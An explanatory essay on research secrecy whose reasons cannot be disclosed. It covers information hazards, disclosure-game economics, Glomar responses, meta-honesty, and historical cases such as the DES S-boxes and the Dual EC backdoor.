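# Research secrecy whose reasons cannot be disclosed, and how outsiders can judge it

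## What can be withheld: the findings, the reason and the restriction itself

Research secrecy means deliberately withholding something researchers have learned. Scientists usually publish their findings, and when they don't, they can normally say why. For example, a patent application may be pending, or the data may contain patients' medical records. But sometimes the reason is as sensitive as the finding, so the researchers withhold both. This happens in research on weapons, biology, cryptography and artificial intelligence (AI).

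On 5 December 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that the internet depends on. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. People who rely on encryption would like to know which systems are weak and why the companies can't say, but a complete public explanation would also tell attackers what they could do with the information.

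### Three layers

A researcher can separately withhold the content of the work, the reason for withholding it, and the fact that any restriction exists. In an invented example, Ines works at a small nonprofit that studies how to make AI models easier to understand. Late in a project, she notices that one of her changes also lets her train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power. She believes that AI is already advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe, so she decides not to make the change public.

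Suppose a researcher withholds only the findings. She tells her funder that the project produced a result and that she won't publish it because it would cut training costs about tenfold. The funder doesn't learn the method but can still question her reason, for example by asking whether a tenfold saving is plausible or whether the big companies already know the method.

Now suppose Ines withholds the reason as well, saying only that she has a result and can't discuss why she is keeping it secret. The funder can no longer argue about training costs, only about whether Ines is careful and whether she gains anything by the secrecy. If she also hides the restriction itself, she leaves the result out of the annual report and says the project is going slowly. The funder asks nothing because it doesn't know that anything is being withheld. Ines has also come close to lying, which she could avoid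 as long as she admitted that a restriction existed.

First-order secrecy withholds the content, while second-order secrecy withholds the reason for the restriction or the fact that there is one. These terms come from writing about government. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) drew on the political scientist Dennis Thompson to contrast "first-order" secrets with "second-order" publicity about the rules for keeping them. For example, US citizens can't read classified files, but they can read the rules for classifying them in a published executive order.

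### Why reasons leak content

If Ines gives her reason and the funder repeats it at a conference, a rival developer learns that a tenfold saving exists, that it is somehow related to interpretability work, and that a small team found it without much hardware.

As a made-up example of what that is worth, suppose the rival thought there was a 5% chance that such a saving existed. A search would cost $1 million and, if the method existed, would certainly find it and bring in $10 million. Before Ines speaks, the expected return is $500,000, less than the cost, so the rival doesn't search. If the rival believes her, the expected return rises to close to $10 million. The search also becomes cheaper, because she has said roughly where to look.

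Ines is worried about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or helps somebody do it. (False information can also do plenty of damage, but Bostrom set it aside.) Some of his types of hazard fit the layers quite well. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous, and Ines's method is a hazard of this type. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb is an idea hazard, because a capable team may need no more than the general notion, and a demonstration that the thing is possible can be enough to start them copying it. Ines's reason for hiding her method is an idea hazard too.

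Saying "I can't tell you why" can itself be risky, because an adversary who sees an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. Bostrom described such risks as attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. He gave the example of *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

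It is hard to know how often concealment backfires like this. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected notes on the literature about information hazards. According to one note, articles on the effect keep reusing the same ten or so examples. When suppression succeeds, there is nothing to write an article about. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm but left open how common or serious they are.

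A researcher can give a vaguer reason, which reveals less but also persuades less, and may be useless to people who need to act on it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, faced this problem in December 2026 after a briefing on the cryptographic discoveries. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reported that he told the public the matter was a big deal and that he couldn't give all the details yet. US officials also stopped short of explaining what the AI systems had found, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. But businesses can't replace their encryption without knowing which encryption to replace, and Prince went on to advise people to treat anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two very common methods, as affected.

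That advice helped defenders, but it also narrowed the possibilities for anyone trying to reconstruct the finding. It probably revealed little, because the government was already telling people to move from RSA and elliptic curves to "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Sometimes even a vague version reveals too much. Companies that make DNA to order need to refuse dangerous requests, but a public list of the sequences they refuse would show people who want to cause harm which ones to look for. Nonlinear's notes describe a proposal from the SecureDNA project that is second-order secrecy by design. It aimed to let only the discoverers of a hazard, and perhaps a couple of other experts, know that anyone considers it hazardous.

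### Shallow and deep secrets

Outsiders can decide whether to look into a secret only if they know it exists. Pozen calls a secret shallow if they know this and deep if they don't, terms he took from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. For example, if an employee learns that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance last week, but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow. It would be deep if she had no idea that there was a meeting.

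Pozen treated a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they find out. On this scale, Ines's secret is very shallow when she gives her reason. It gets deeper when she stops giving the reason, but it is still shallow because the funder knows that something is missing. It becomes deep only when she hides the restriction too. Second-order secrecy can therefore be shallow or deep, and the remedies differ. A freedom of information request can work against a shallow government secret, unless the agency refuses to say whether the records exist (a Glomar response). It is little use against a deep one, because the person asking has to describe the records.

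The same secret can be shallow or deep depending on how it is described, a complication Pozen called the problem of specification. During the Second World War, Americans assumed that their government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one. The bomb was a shallow secret if described as "a weapons programme" but a deep one if described as "an atomic weapons programme". Similarly, nobody doubts that AI companies have unpublished results, but outsiders can't infer from this that any particular result exists.

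Pozen argued that deep secrets are usually worse than shallow ones. Outsiders can't correct a plan they have never heard of. When the secret comes out they feel duped, and unhappy insiders have few people to complain to other than a newspaper. He allowed exceptions. For example, a disease agency that is still studying a new virus might reasonably say nothing for a while, because even a general announcement could start a panic. But he worried that in such cases the people keeping the secret also decide what counts as a good outcome.

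I would be wrong to treat this as settled by evidence.

Pozen conceded that the claim would be very hard to test, since a researcher can study only the deep secrets that have come to light. He was also writing about governments, which owe their citizens an account of what they do. A private researcher owes the public less, so Pozen's argument applies only partly to Ines.

### Who imposes the silence

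Often the researcher decides what to withhold. Ines is acting on her own judgement that the result is hazardous, not under orders. A whole organisation can do the same, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it made most of its results "nondisclosed-by-default" (*2018 update our new research directions*, 2018). Such a restriction typically covers the content and any part of the reason that would hint at it. The researcher can still say that the restriction exists, and can change her mind at any time. The weakness is that nobody has to check her judgement. Nonlinear's notes mention a temptation in biosecurity research to point to particular risks in order to justify one's own existence, and add that AI safety might have the same problem.

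Employers often use contracts to keep staff from disclosing information. Bostrom listed non-disclosure agreements among the tools that firms use to keep valuable knowledge from competitors, along with patents, physical security and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Such an agreement usually forbids an employee to share methods, data or plans, whether or not sharing them could hurt anyone. The reason is usually obvious, since the firm wants to keep its advantage, and most employees can say that they have signed an agreement. Some can't. OpenAI's exit agreements, for instance, barred departing staff from mentioning the agreement.

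Governments can withhold the most. Ordinary classification hides a document under public rules, but Pozen pointed to "unacknowledged" US programmes whose existence and purpose are classified. An official who works on one is not allowed to explain her silence or admit that she is keeping a secret. Governments also make requests, which are harder for outsiders to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had consulted closely with the US government on what to disclose and when. That wording does not make clear how much of the silence was the companies' own choice.

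A commercial partner may share unreleased work on condition that the recipient doesn't repeat it, and the condition can also cover the partner's name or the fact that the two firms are talking. Because the secret belongs to the partner, the recipient can't release it even if she thinks the secrecy is silly. People outside any business deal can be in a similar position. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had specific information about a coming advance in the theory of code-breaking but could give no more detail, except that it would not put working systems in imminent danger. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reported that he distinguished this from rumours of more dangerous findings, about which he had no concrete information.

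Several of these constraints can apply to one person at once. If Ines has her own worries about the result, is bound by an employment contract and has had a request for secrecy from a government official, "I can't say" could refer to any of them, and her listeners can't tell which is keeping her from speaking.

### The contrast with software flaws

Security researchers routinely withhold dangerous information, but with much less mystery. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a program tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. The alternative, full disclosure, is to tell everyone at once. Critics object that attackers can then use the flaw before anyone repairs it. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reported that security specialists widely believe disclosure should happen in stages and the public should eventually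 be told. Specialists still disagree about how long to wait.

This works because the reason, "The developer hasn't fixed it yet", is true of almost every newly reported flaw and so reveals almost nothing about this one. The researcher can also name a date, say ninety days away, after which anyone can read the details and judge whether the concern was justified.

Ines has no such date, because no developer can patch the fact that models are cheaper to train than people thought. If her result is hazardous, it stays hazardous until somebody else finds it. The cryptographic weaknesses are an intermediate case. Nobody can repair the mathematics, but users can switch to other algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic expected to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

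### What an outsider is left with

Ines may be right about her result, or she may have made a mistake. Perhaps the saving disappears on larger models, which a competent reviewer would have noticed in an afternoon. Hall and colleagues described how security specialists have learned from long experience that faults come to light sooner when many people can examine a system, which secrecy prevents. Ines may also be keeping her work secret because she enjoys being someone who knows something dangerous, because her employer plans to sell the method, or because the project failed and she doesn't want the funder to find out.

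In each of these cases, the researcher can say that she has a result but can't explain why she is keeping it secret. People usually tell good secrecy from bad by asking for the reasons and checking whether they hold up. That doesn't work here, because a researcher with an excellent reason has to refuse to give it, just as a fraud would.

Outsiders can easily misjudge research secrecy, as some did in late 2026. Anthropic had shared draft papers on lattice cryptography, a newer family of encryption methods, with outside cryptographers and the US government before releasing them on 30 November. By then rumours of broken encryption had spread widely, but the papers turned out to pose no practical danger to systems in use. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the critic Elliot Glazer, who called the weeks of secrecy shameful and blamed them for unnecessary panic.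 He may have been right about those papers, but some people went further and wrongly assumed that nothing else lay behind the rumours. On 2 December the US National Security Agency issued a warning about separate, unpublished discoveries.

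## What outsiders can infer from a refusal to explain

A refusal to explain is evidence of bad reasons, because people with bad reasons have more cause to refuse than people with good ones. The evidence is weaker when more people with good reasons would also refuse. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more than their buyers, and much of what they found also applies to researchers.

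### Why silence can look like the worst case

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box exactly, vaguely ("at least three") or not at all, but can't label it falsely, because anyone can open it later and count.

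If a seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and reveals the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. Suppose many researchers are each withholding a result, and we score each one's reason from 0 (an excuse for a failed project) to 1 (a reason any fair-minded person would accept). The scores are spread evenly, explaining has no downside in itself, and listeners can check every explanation.

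If nobody explains, listeners give everyone the average score, 0.5. That underrates a researcher whose reason deserves 0.8, so she explains, and so does everyone else above 0.5. The people still silent score between 0 and 0.5, so listeners lower their estimate to 0.25. Everyone above 0.25 then gains by explaining. The estimate falls to 0.125, then to about 0.06, and keeps falling until only those who score zero have nothing to gain from explaining.

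Listeners don't have to go through these rounds. Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience with a seller, because they can work out how the rounds end from the seller's incentives.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may omit some but can't misreport any. It proved that if the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, and each side does the best it can given what the other does, the salesman conceals nothing that matters. The buyer assumes that anything missing is bad, which Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This second version is probably closer to how a funder should read an annual report.

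Unravelling is the argument behind the common suspicion that if a researcher had a good reason, she would give it. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two of the strong assumptions the argument needs: the market knows that the manager has the information, and disclosing it is free.

If Ines, the researcher in the invented example who found a much cheaper way to train AI models, explained her secrecy, she would reveal to rivals that the saving exists. When explaining does this kind of harm, unravelling stops partway, because people whose reasons fall below some threshold do better by staying silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this result to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. For example, if every researcher loses 0.2 points by explaining, everyone below 0.4 stays silent and listeners value silence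 at 0.2. A researcher at exactly 0.4 would end up with 0.2 either way. Silence is still a bad sign in this case, but listeners can no longer infer that the reason behind it is the worst possible.

### When some researchers may not speak

Milgrom found it odd that the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

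In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) addressed the closely related question of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His answer was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes the silent firm in Dye's setting as possibly "uninformed or unable to disclose". The second possibility fits a researcher under a gag, meaning any contract, order or request that stops her from explaining.

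The adapted model keeps the scores from 0 to 1 and adds a probability p that a researcher is free to explain. Otherwise she is under a gag. Gags are random and don't depend on how good the reason is. Listeners can't tell who is free, so they give every silence the same score, t. A free researcher explains if her reason scores above t and stays silent if it scores below.

Some of the silent people are under a gag. They make up a fraction 1 − p of all researchers, and because gags fall at random, their average score is 1/2. The rest are free but have something to hide. They make up a fraction p × t of all researchers and have scores spread evenly between 0 and t, so their average is t/2. Listeners who reason correctly value silence at the average over both groups:

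t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

The top line adds up the scores of the silent researchers, and the bottom line counts them. Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, whose positive solution simplifies to

t = √(1 − p) / [1 + √(1 − p)]

| Chance that a researcher is free to explain (p) | Score given to silence (t) | Share of silent researchers who could have explained |
|---|---|---|
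| 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Silence should count less against researchers when it is more believable that gags exist. If half of all researchers are under a gag, listeners should value silence at 0.41, which is not far below the average of 0.5, so they should barely hold it against anyone. If only one in ten is under a gag, its value falls to 0.24, and about two-thirds of the silent researchers are hiding something.

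When gags are common, a researcher who is free to explain can also more easily pass as gagged by staying silent. Suppose her reason scores 0.3. If gags are rare, she will explain, because listeners would assume a score of only 0.24 if she didn't. If gags are common, she keeps quiet, and listeners credit her with a better reason than she has. Persuading the public that secret restrictions are widespread therefore helps silent researchers whether or not they are under one.

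Other models show an effect in the same direction. According to *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), silence is likelier to mean concealment when the sender is likelier to have information. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the sender's side of Dye's result, in which a sender who is likelier to have evidence reveals a wider range of it. The effect doesn't depend on Dye's set-up. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) studied a general class of persuasion games and found that full truth-telling stops being an equilibrium once the audience is unsure what the sender knows.

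This harms innocent people. With p at 90%, a gagged researcher whose reason deserves 0.9 still gets 0.24. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) similarly finds that receivers doubt senders who hold little data, even truthful ones, because a sender with plenty of data could have picked out the same favourable evidence. A small nonprofit with a single unpublished result is probably in that position.

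She would do much better if she could prove that the gag exists. Suppose every researcher under a gag can show listeners the contract with the sensitive parts blacked out. Listeners then give those researchers 0.5, the average for people under gags. Anyone who stays silent without showing a contract must be free to explain, so unravelling starts again and the value of that silence falls to zero. Listeners can therefore tell the two groups apart without learning any secrets. Researchers can't prove the gag this way if their agreement forbids them to mention it.

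The assumption that gags fall at random is hardest to defend for hazardous research. Ines can't explain herself because her reason is a good one. If the reasons of gagged researchers averaged 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give silence a value of 0.61 with half of researchers gagged and 0.32 with one in ten gagged. In the first case, silence would barely count against anyone, since the average over all researchers would be 0.65. But to use these higher numbers, a listener must already believe that most gags protect the public, which is what sceptics of research secrecy doubt. For commercial gags, the average could easily be below 0.5.

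### Neither confirming nor denying

In the early 1970s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. Its ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, was supposedly there to mine manganese for the businessman Howard Hughes. Parts of the story reached the press after burglars broke into a Hughes safe that held a document about the project. The CIA's director persuaded many editors not to publish, and they held the story until a columnist broke it in March 1975. Harriet Phillippi, a journalist at *Rolling Stone*, then asked the CIA for its records of its efforts to delay the story.

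The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any such records existed. Newspapers had already described the project, but a leak is not an official acknowledgement, and admitting to the records would have been one (US Office of Government Information Services, 2024). *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer* (Langbart, 2024) covers earlier uses of the phrase, and *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025) traces the wording to at least 1840. But this was the first time an agency refused to say whether it had the records someone had requested, and such a refusal is still called a Glomar response.

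Phillippi sued, and the trial court ruled for the CIA after reading two sealed statements from the government without her lawyer present. A federal appeals court reversed the ruling in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976). It accepted that a judge might sometimes have to read a secret justification in private, since there were no acknowledged documents to inspect. But the CIA first had to explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as it could, and Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge the explanation. One judge dissented, arguing that Congress had already exempted the CIA from disclosing such things and that no elaborate procedure was necessary. The majority's approach gives outsiders a public explanation to challenge even when they can't learn whether there is a secret.

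A Glomar response protects a secret only if people also use it when they have nothing to hide. Suppose 10 of 100 similar organisations have a certain kind of secret, so an outsider who knows nothing else puts the chance at 10% for each. A reporter asks all 100 about it.

When a reporter questions 100 research groups, 10 of which have a secret, how much a refusal reveals depends on how many of the other 90 also refuse. If none of them do, any group that refuses must have a secret. If half of them do, 10 of the 55 refusals come from groups with a secret, so the chance that a group that refuses has one is about 18%. If all 100 groups refuse, the reporter learns nothing and the chance stays at 10%.

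Refusing even half of the time when there is no secret is effective, but always refusing puts an organisation with nothing to hide at a disadvantage, because it could bring the reporter's estimate down to zero by truthfully saying no. Each organisation that does so makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious. If 80 of the 90 organisations without a secret deny having one, only 20 refusals are left, and each has a 50% chance of concealing a secret. This is unravelling again, and it is why a refusal policy has to be in place before anyone asks.

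Even a perfect policy, under which a refusal to explain carries no information, leaves people's existing suspicions unchanged. If rumours have convinced someone that a secret is 60% likely, as may have happened to some people during the cryptography scare of late 2026, the estimate remains 60% after the refusal.

Phillippi's case returned to the appeals court five years later. In May 1977 the government had stopped refusing to answer and admitted to having 154 documents. It released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld the other four. She wanted the rest. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1981), the judges sided with the CIA. They wrote that there might be much left to hide, and if not, "that itself may be worth hiding". They reasoned that the submarine story might be a fallback cover, prepared in case the mining story failed. If the CIA sometimes relied on such stories,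 it would do well to treat true leaks and planted ones alike, so that foreign agencies couldn't tell them apart.

This is the same reasoning as in the example of the 100 organisations. It is sound, but it would support a refusal in almost any case. The requirement that the CIA defend its position with specific statements prevented that here, although the judges gave those statements substantial weight and Phillippi had little to rebut them with.

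### Openness about when one would conceal something

An organisation can consistently refuse to answer one kind of question, but a person can hardly refuse to answer everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). Suppose he hid a fugitive marijuana seller from the police last night. His refusal to say what he was doing would reveal nothing only if he also refused to say what he did on every ordinary evening, and he would have to do the same for anything else he might ever want to conceal. He would soon be unable to answer any questions. He thought consistent refusal works for narrow subjects, such as whether a submarine is carrying nuclear weapons.

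Yudkowsky proposed a two-part rule that he called meta-honesty. A person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person normally is, and when somebody asks under what circumstances she would lie or mislead, she should answer with complete honesty. He insisted that admitting to being a liar doesn't give someone permission to lie. Before making any exception, a person should ask whether she would publicly defend it as a case where even very honest people should lie.

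The rule lets listeners work out what an answer excludes. If Yudkowsky tells a friend he stayed at home last night, the friend can conclude that he wasn't on a secret date, because he has said he would refuse to answer rather than lie about one. But he could still have been hiding a fugitive, because he has said he would lie about that.

Such conversations could easily be used to extract the secret, so Yudkowsky added safeguards. Questions must stay general, and people should decline any that come too close to actual events, whether or not they have something to hide. He also suggests drawing a random number and acting more evasively than usual if it is zero, so that some refusals are meaningless, as with the organisations that refuse to answer about secrets they don't have. People must never lie about their own rules.

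If Ines applied meta-honesty to her research, she would tell her funder in advance how she would behave. She might say that she would withhold a result that made training much cheaper, and that she would admit to withholding something without saying why. She might also promise never to report falsely that a project had failed. The funder could then object to these rules before there was any secret to protect. If Ines later reported a failure, the funder would know what she had promised about such reports.

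Yudkowsky raised several objections to his own proposal. People tend to take a rule seriously only if it sounds absolute, so openly discussing the exceptions to "don't lie" may weaken it. The proposal may also be too subtle, so people could remember it as permission to lie whenever they would admit the lie if asked in exactly the right way. He offered to retract it if it went badly in practice.

*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a 2019 reply, challenged the stricter code that Yudkowsky had started from, which forbids saying anything literally false. It points out that words have many meanings depending on context, and that even "literally" is hard to define. This matters for research secrecy because a researcher who avoids only literal falsehoods can still mislead people. "The project is going slowly" could be true of Ines's official project and still leave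 her funder with a completely false picture.

Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, was more sympathetic. He wrote that he couldn't require the people around him to be more honest than he thought he could be, but that they still needed to be able to discuss where each of them drew the line. One of his sample answers is that he might lie outright to free a friend unjustly imprisoned by a corrupt government. Such an answer is useful between people who already trust each other somewhat, but nearly worthless against a fraud, who can describe admirable rules and then ignore them. Yudkowsky wrote that the foundation is only as reliable as "the person's claim to be meta-honest at all".

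### Debating the policy instead of the secret

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political scientist Dennis Thompson applied a related idea to governments. He argued that secrecy is acceptable in a democracy only if citizens can publicly debate the policy of keeping the secret. For example, people can argue about whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing where the cars are.

Immanuel Kant had earlier proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle can't survive publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this test applies to the principle, not to the particular action or its motive, which leaves some room for real secrets. But an official can apply Kant's test alone, whereas Thompson wanted the public to have the argument.

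Thompson's condition is more demanding than the usual defence of state secrecy, that it is necessary. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog describes how that defence sets security against citizens' right to hold officials to account. The post questions whether secrecy can be justified by giving accountability priority only until a threat becomes severe enough. In practice, the officials who want the secret are often the only ones who know how severe the threat is. Thompson's condition at least requires them to defend the threshold beforehand, to people who may disagree about where to set it.

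A published secrecy policy doesn't show whether officials follow it. In *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar asked how citizens can oversee officials through elections when they lack the information needed to judge them. A voter may approve of a rule that protects only dangerous secrets and never find out that officials are using it to cover up embarrassing ones.

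A private research organisation has no voters, but it can meet part of the condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publicly announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018, so people could criticise the policy without seeing any results. Donors who disliked it could stop giving, but people who might suffer from a badly kept secret or benefit from a published one had no comparable way to object.

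The wording and timing of such a policy matter. "We withhold hazardous results" is too vague to debate. If Ines's nonprofit announces that it will withhold any result that halves the cost of training, funders have something specific to debate, and the announcement reveals little if it comes before any discovery. The same announcement a week after her discovery would nearly reveal what she found. Regular reports can also reveal too much. If the nonprofit publishes the number of results it withheld each year and the number goes from zero to one, outsiders can tell roughly when the discovery happened.

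### Where the models fail

Unravelling needs claims that listeners can check. Grossman contrasted the apples with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't easily verify. The claim "I have an excellent reason, but I can't tell you what it is" is also hard to check. A researcher whose reason deserves 0.1 can say it as easily as one whose reason deserves 0.9, so the statement alone should hardly change anyone's view.

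Grossman's remedy was a warranty tied to something that people can observe later. A lawyer who can't prove her skill can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses. Ines could likewise promise to repay a $200,000 grant if a reviewer decides in five years that her result wasn't worth hiding. The promise costs her $20,000 on average if she is sincere and has a 90% chance of satisfying the reviewer, but $180,000 if she is bluffing and has a 10% chance. The offer is informative because it would cost a bluffer much more. It fails if the result must stay secret from every possible reviewer, or if the bluffer expects to have no money in five years.

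Listeners also need to know that gags exist. Someone unaware of them will reason as if p were 100% and give silent researchers a score of zero, even if half of all researchers are gagged and their reasons average 0.5. Outsiders' ignorance of a gag can also help the organisation. Until outsiders learned about OpenAI's exit agreements, they could easily take former employees' silence as a lack of complaints.

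People who benefit from this ignorance may deliberately preserve it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal, such as an employer or a buyer, who hasn't thought of every type of agent they might be dealing with. The agent sometimes does best by not making the principal aware of the missing type. Reasoning about silence doesn't help a listener who doesn't know there is a question to ask.

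The models also depend on everyone agreeing about what good news is. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses speakers who may prefer to say nothing because they are unsure what their audience wants. Ines's discovery would delight an investor but alarm a funder who thinks AI is moving too fast. If she might be talking to either, silence could be her best choice however good her reason is, so neither listener could infer much from it.

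Finally, most of these people will deal with each other again. Grossman assumed that the seller had no lasting relationship with the buyer, or with anyone the buyer might talk to, because sellers are most tempted to mislead under those conditions. A researcher, however, may depend on the same few funders for decades, so she can build a track record with them.

Suppose a funder thinks a researcher is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful researcher's unexplained secrets turn out to be justified 90% of the time, and a careless one's 50% of the time. After three secrets that turn out to be justified, the funder should be about 85% confident that the researcher is careful. If a fourth turns out to be unjustified, that confidence drops to 54%, close to the original 50%.

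A researcher with such a record can occasionally refuse to explain without losing people's trust, and has a lot to lose by abusing it. But the record grows only when secrets come out and somebody can judge them. Ines's result might stay hazardous for twenty years, and during that time it would give her funder no new evidence for or against trusting her.

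## Cases outside AI where the withheld reasons later became known

The facts behind four well-known cases of research secrecy outside AI eventually came out, so we can compare what people suspected at the time with what was true. Two of the cases involve encryption and the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones.

### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

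In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards, which ran the selection, published every step of the cipher. But IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen the numbers in the cipher's eight central tables, known as S-boxes.

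DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round every table turns six bits (zeros or ones) into four. Ordinary algebra could undo the rest of the cipher, so its security depends on the tables. Critics worried that the tables hid a back door, or "trap door", a pattern that would let anyone who knew it read other people's messages.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records what 42 experts said about this in September 1976. Walter Tuchman of IBM told them his team had accidentally used classified design principles, and the NSA had asked them not to reveal these or the details of any attacks they had tried. John Scantlin, whose company wanted to use DES for large money transfers, said he knew how the cipher worked but not why. The more his company analysed the tables, the more uneasy he became. A researcher from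 Bell Labs wanted to fill the tables with random numbers. His colleague Morris thought well-designed tables must be better than random ones, although the secrecy shocked him too. Most participants accepted IBM's assurance that the tables made the cipher stronger.

IBM was telling the truth. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained that by 1974 he and the other designers knew about an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way she has chosen. Each round of encryption mixes the same bits of the secret key into both messages, so those bits cancel out when she compares the two. For example, if one message has a 1 where the other has a 0, and the key flips both, they still differ. So without knowing the key, she can predict how the difference will probably change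 from round to round. When a pair of encrypted messages differs in the way she predicted, she can work out part of the key.

IBM chose the tables to make these predictions fail. The attacker's best pattern has about a 1 in 234 chance of holding for two rounds. She needs it to hold for 12 rounds, so it has to work six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir similarly estimated that their version of the attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

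IBM couldn't explain the tables without revealing the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. Bostrom would call this reason for secrecy an idea hazard. Academics began publishing the method in 1990, 14 years after the workshop, and Coppersmith's explanation followed in 1994.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but the tables are public, and anyone can check that they follow the rules he listed. Outside researchers had already worked out several of the rules in 1976. He also admitted that, as far as he could remember, the designers hadn't used a stricter rule that would have made DES more resistant to a related attack Mitsuru Matsui had recently found.

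### The shortened key

The critics had a better case about key length. A DES key has 56 bits, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Finding a 56-bit key therefore takes 1/256 as much work as finding a 64-bit one.

At the 1976 workshop, Martin Hellman of Stanford University said that IBM had designed the cipher but the NSA had set the key size, and that the agency had a vested interest in a weak cipher. He thought a $20 million machine could find keys by trying them all. Tuchman thought the machine would cost ten times as much and that nobody would build one.

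Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the NSA's role in the design of DES, with access to classified information. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". IBM agreed that the key was long enough for commercial use. Most of the scientists the committee consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years.

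That forecast was reasonable, but people kept using DES for much longer. In 1987 the NSA proposed a replacement, but the banks had spent a lot of money on DES and asked to keep it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

The NSA had helped protect DES against an attack technique that was still secret, but had also pushed for a key that was easier to guess. Anyone who treated "the NSA is hiding something about DES" as a single claim would therefore have been partly right and partly wrong.

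### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

About thirty years after DES, the NSA supplied another unexplained design to the same standards agency, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The design, a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, produces random-looking numbers that software can use to make encryption keys. NIST included it in a standard in June 2006, alongside three other generators.

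Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on the curve can be added together, so 5 × Q means five copies of Q added up. Multiplying is easy, but finding the multiplier from Q and the result alone is infeasible. The generator keeps a secret number s. It uses s × Q to make its output and s × P to make its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d × Q. She sees some output and recovers s × Q from it, which takes at most 65,536 guesses because the generator leaves off 16 bits. Then she multiplies by d:

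d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives her the next secret number, so she can predict everything the generator produces from then on.

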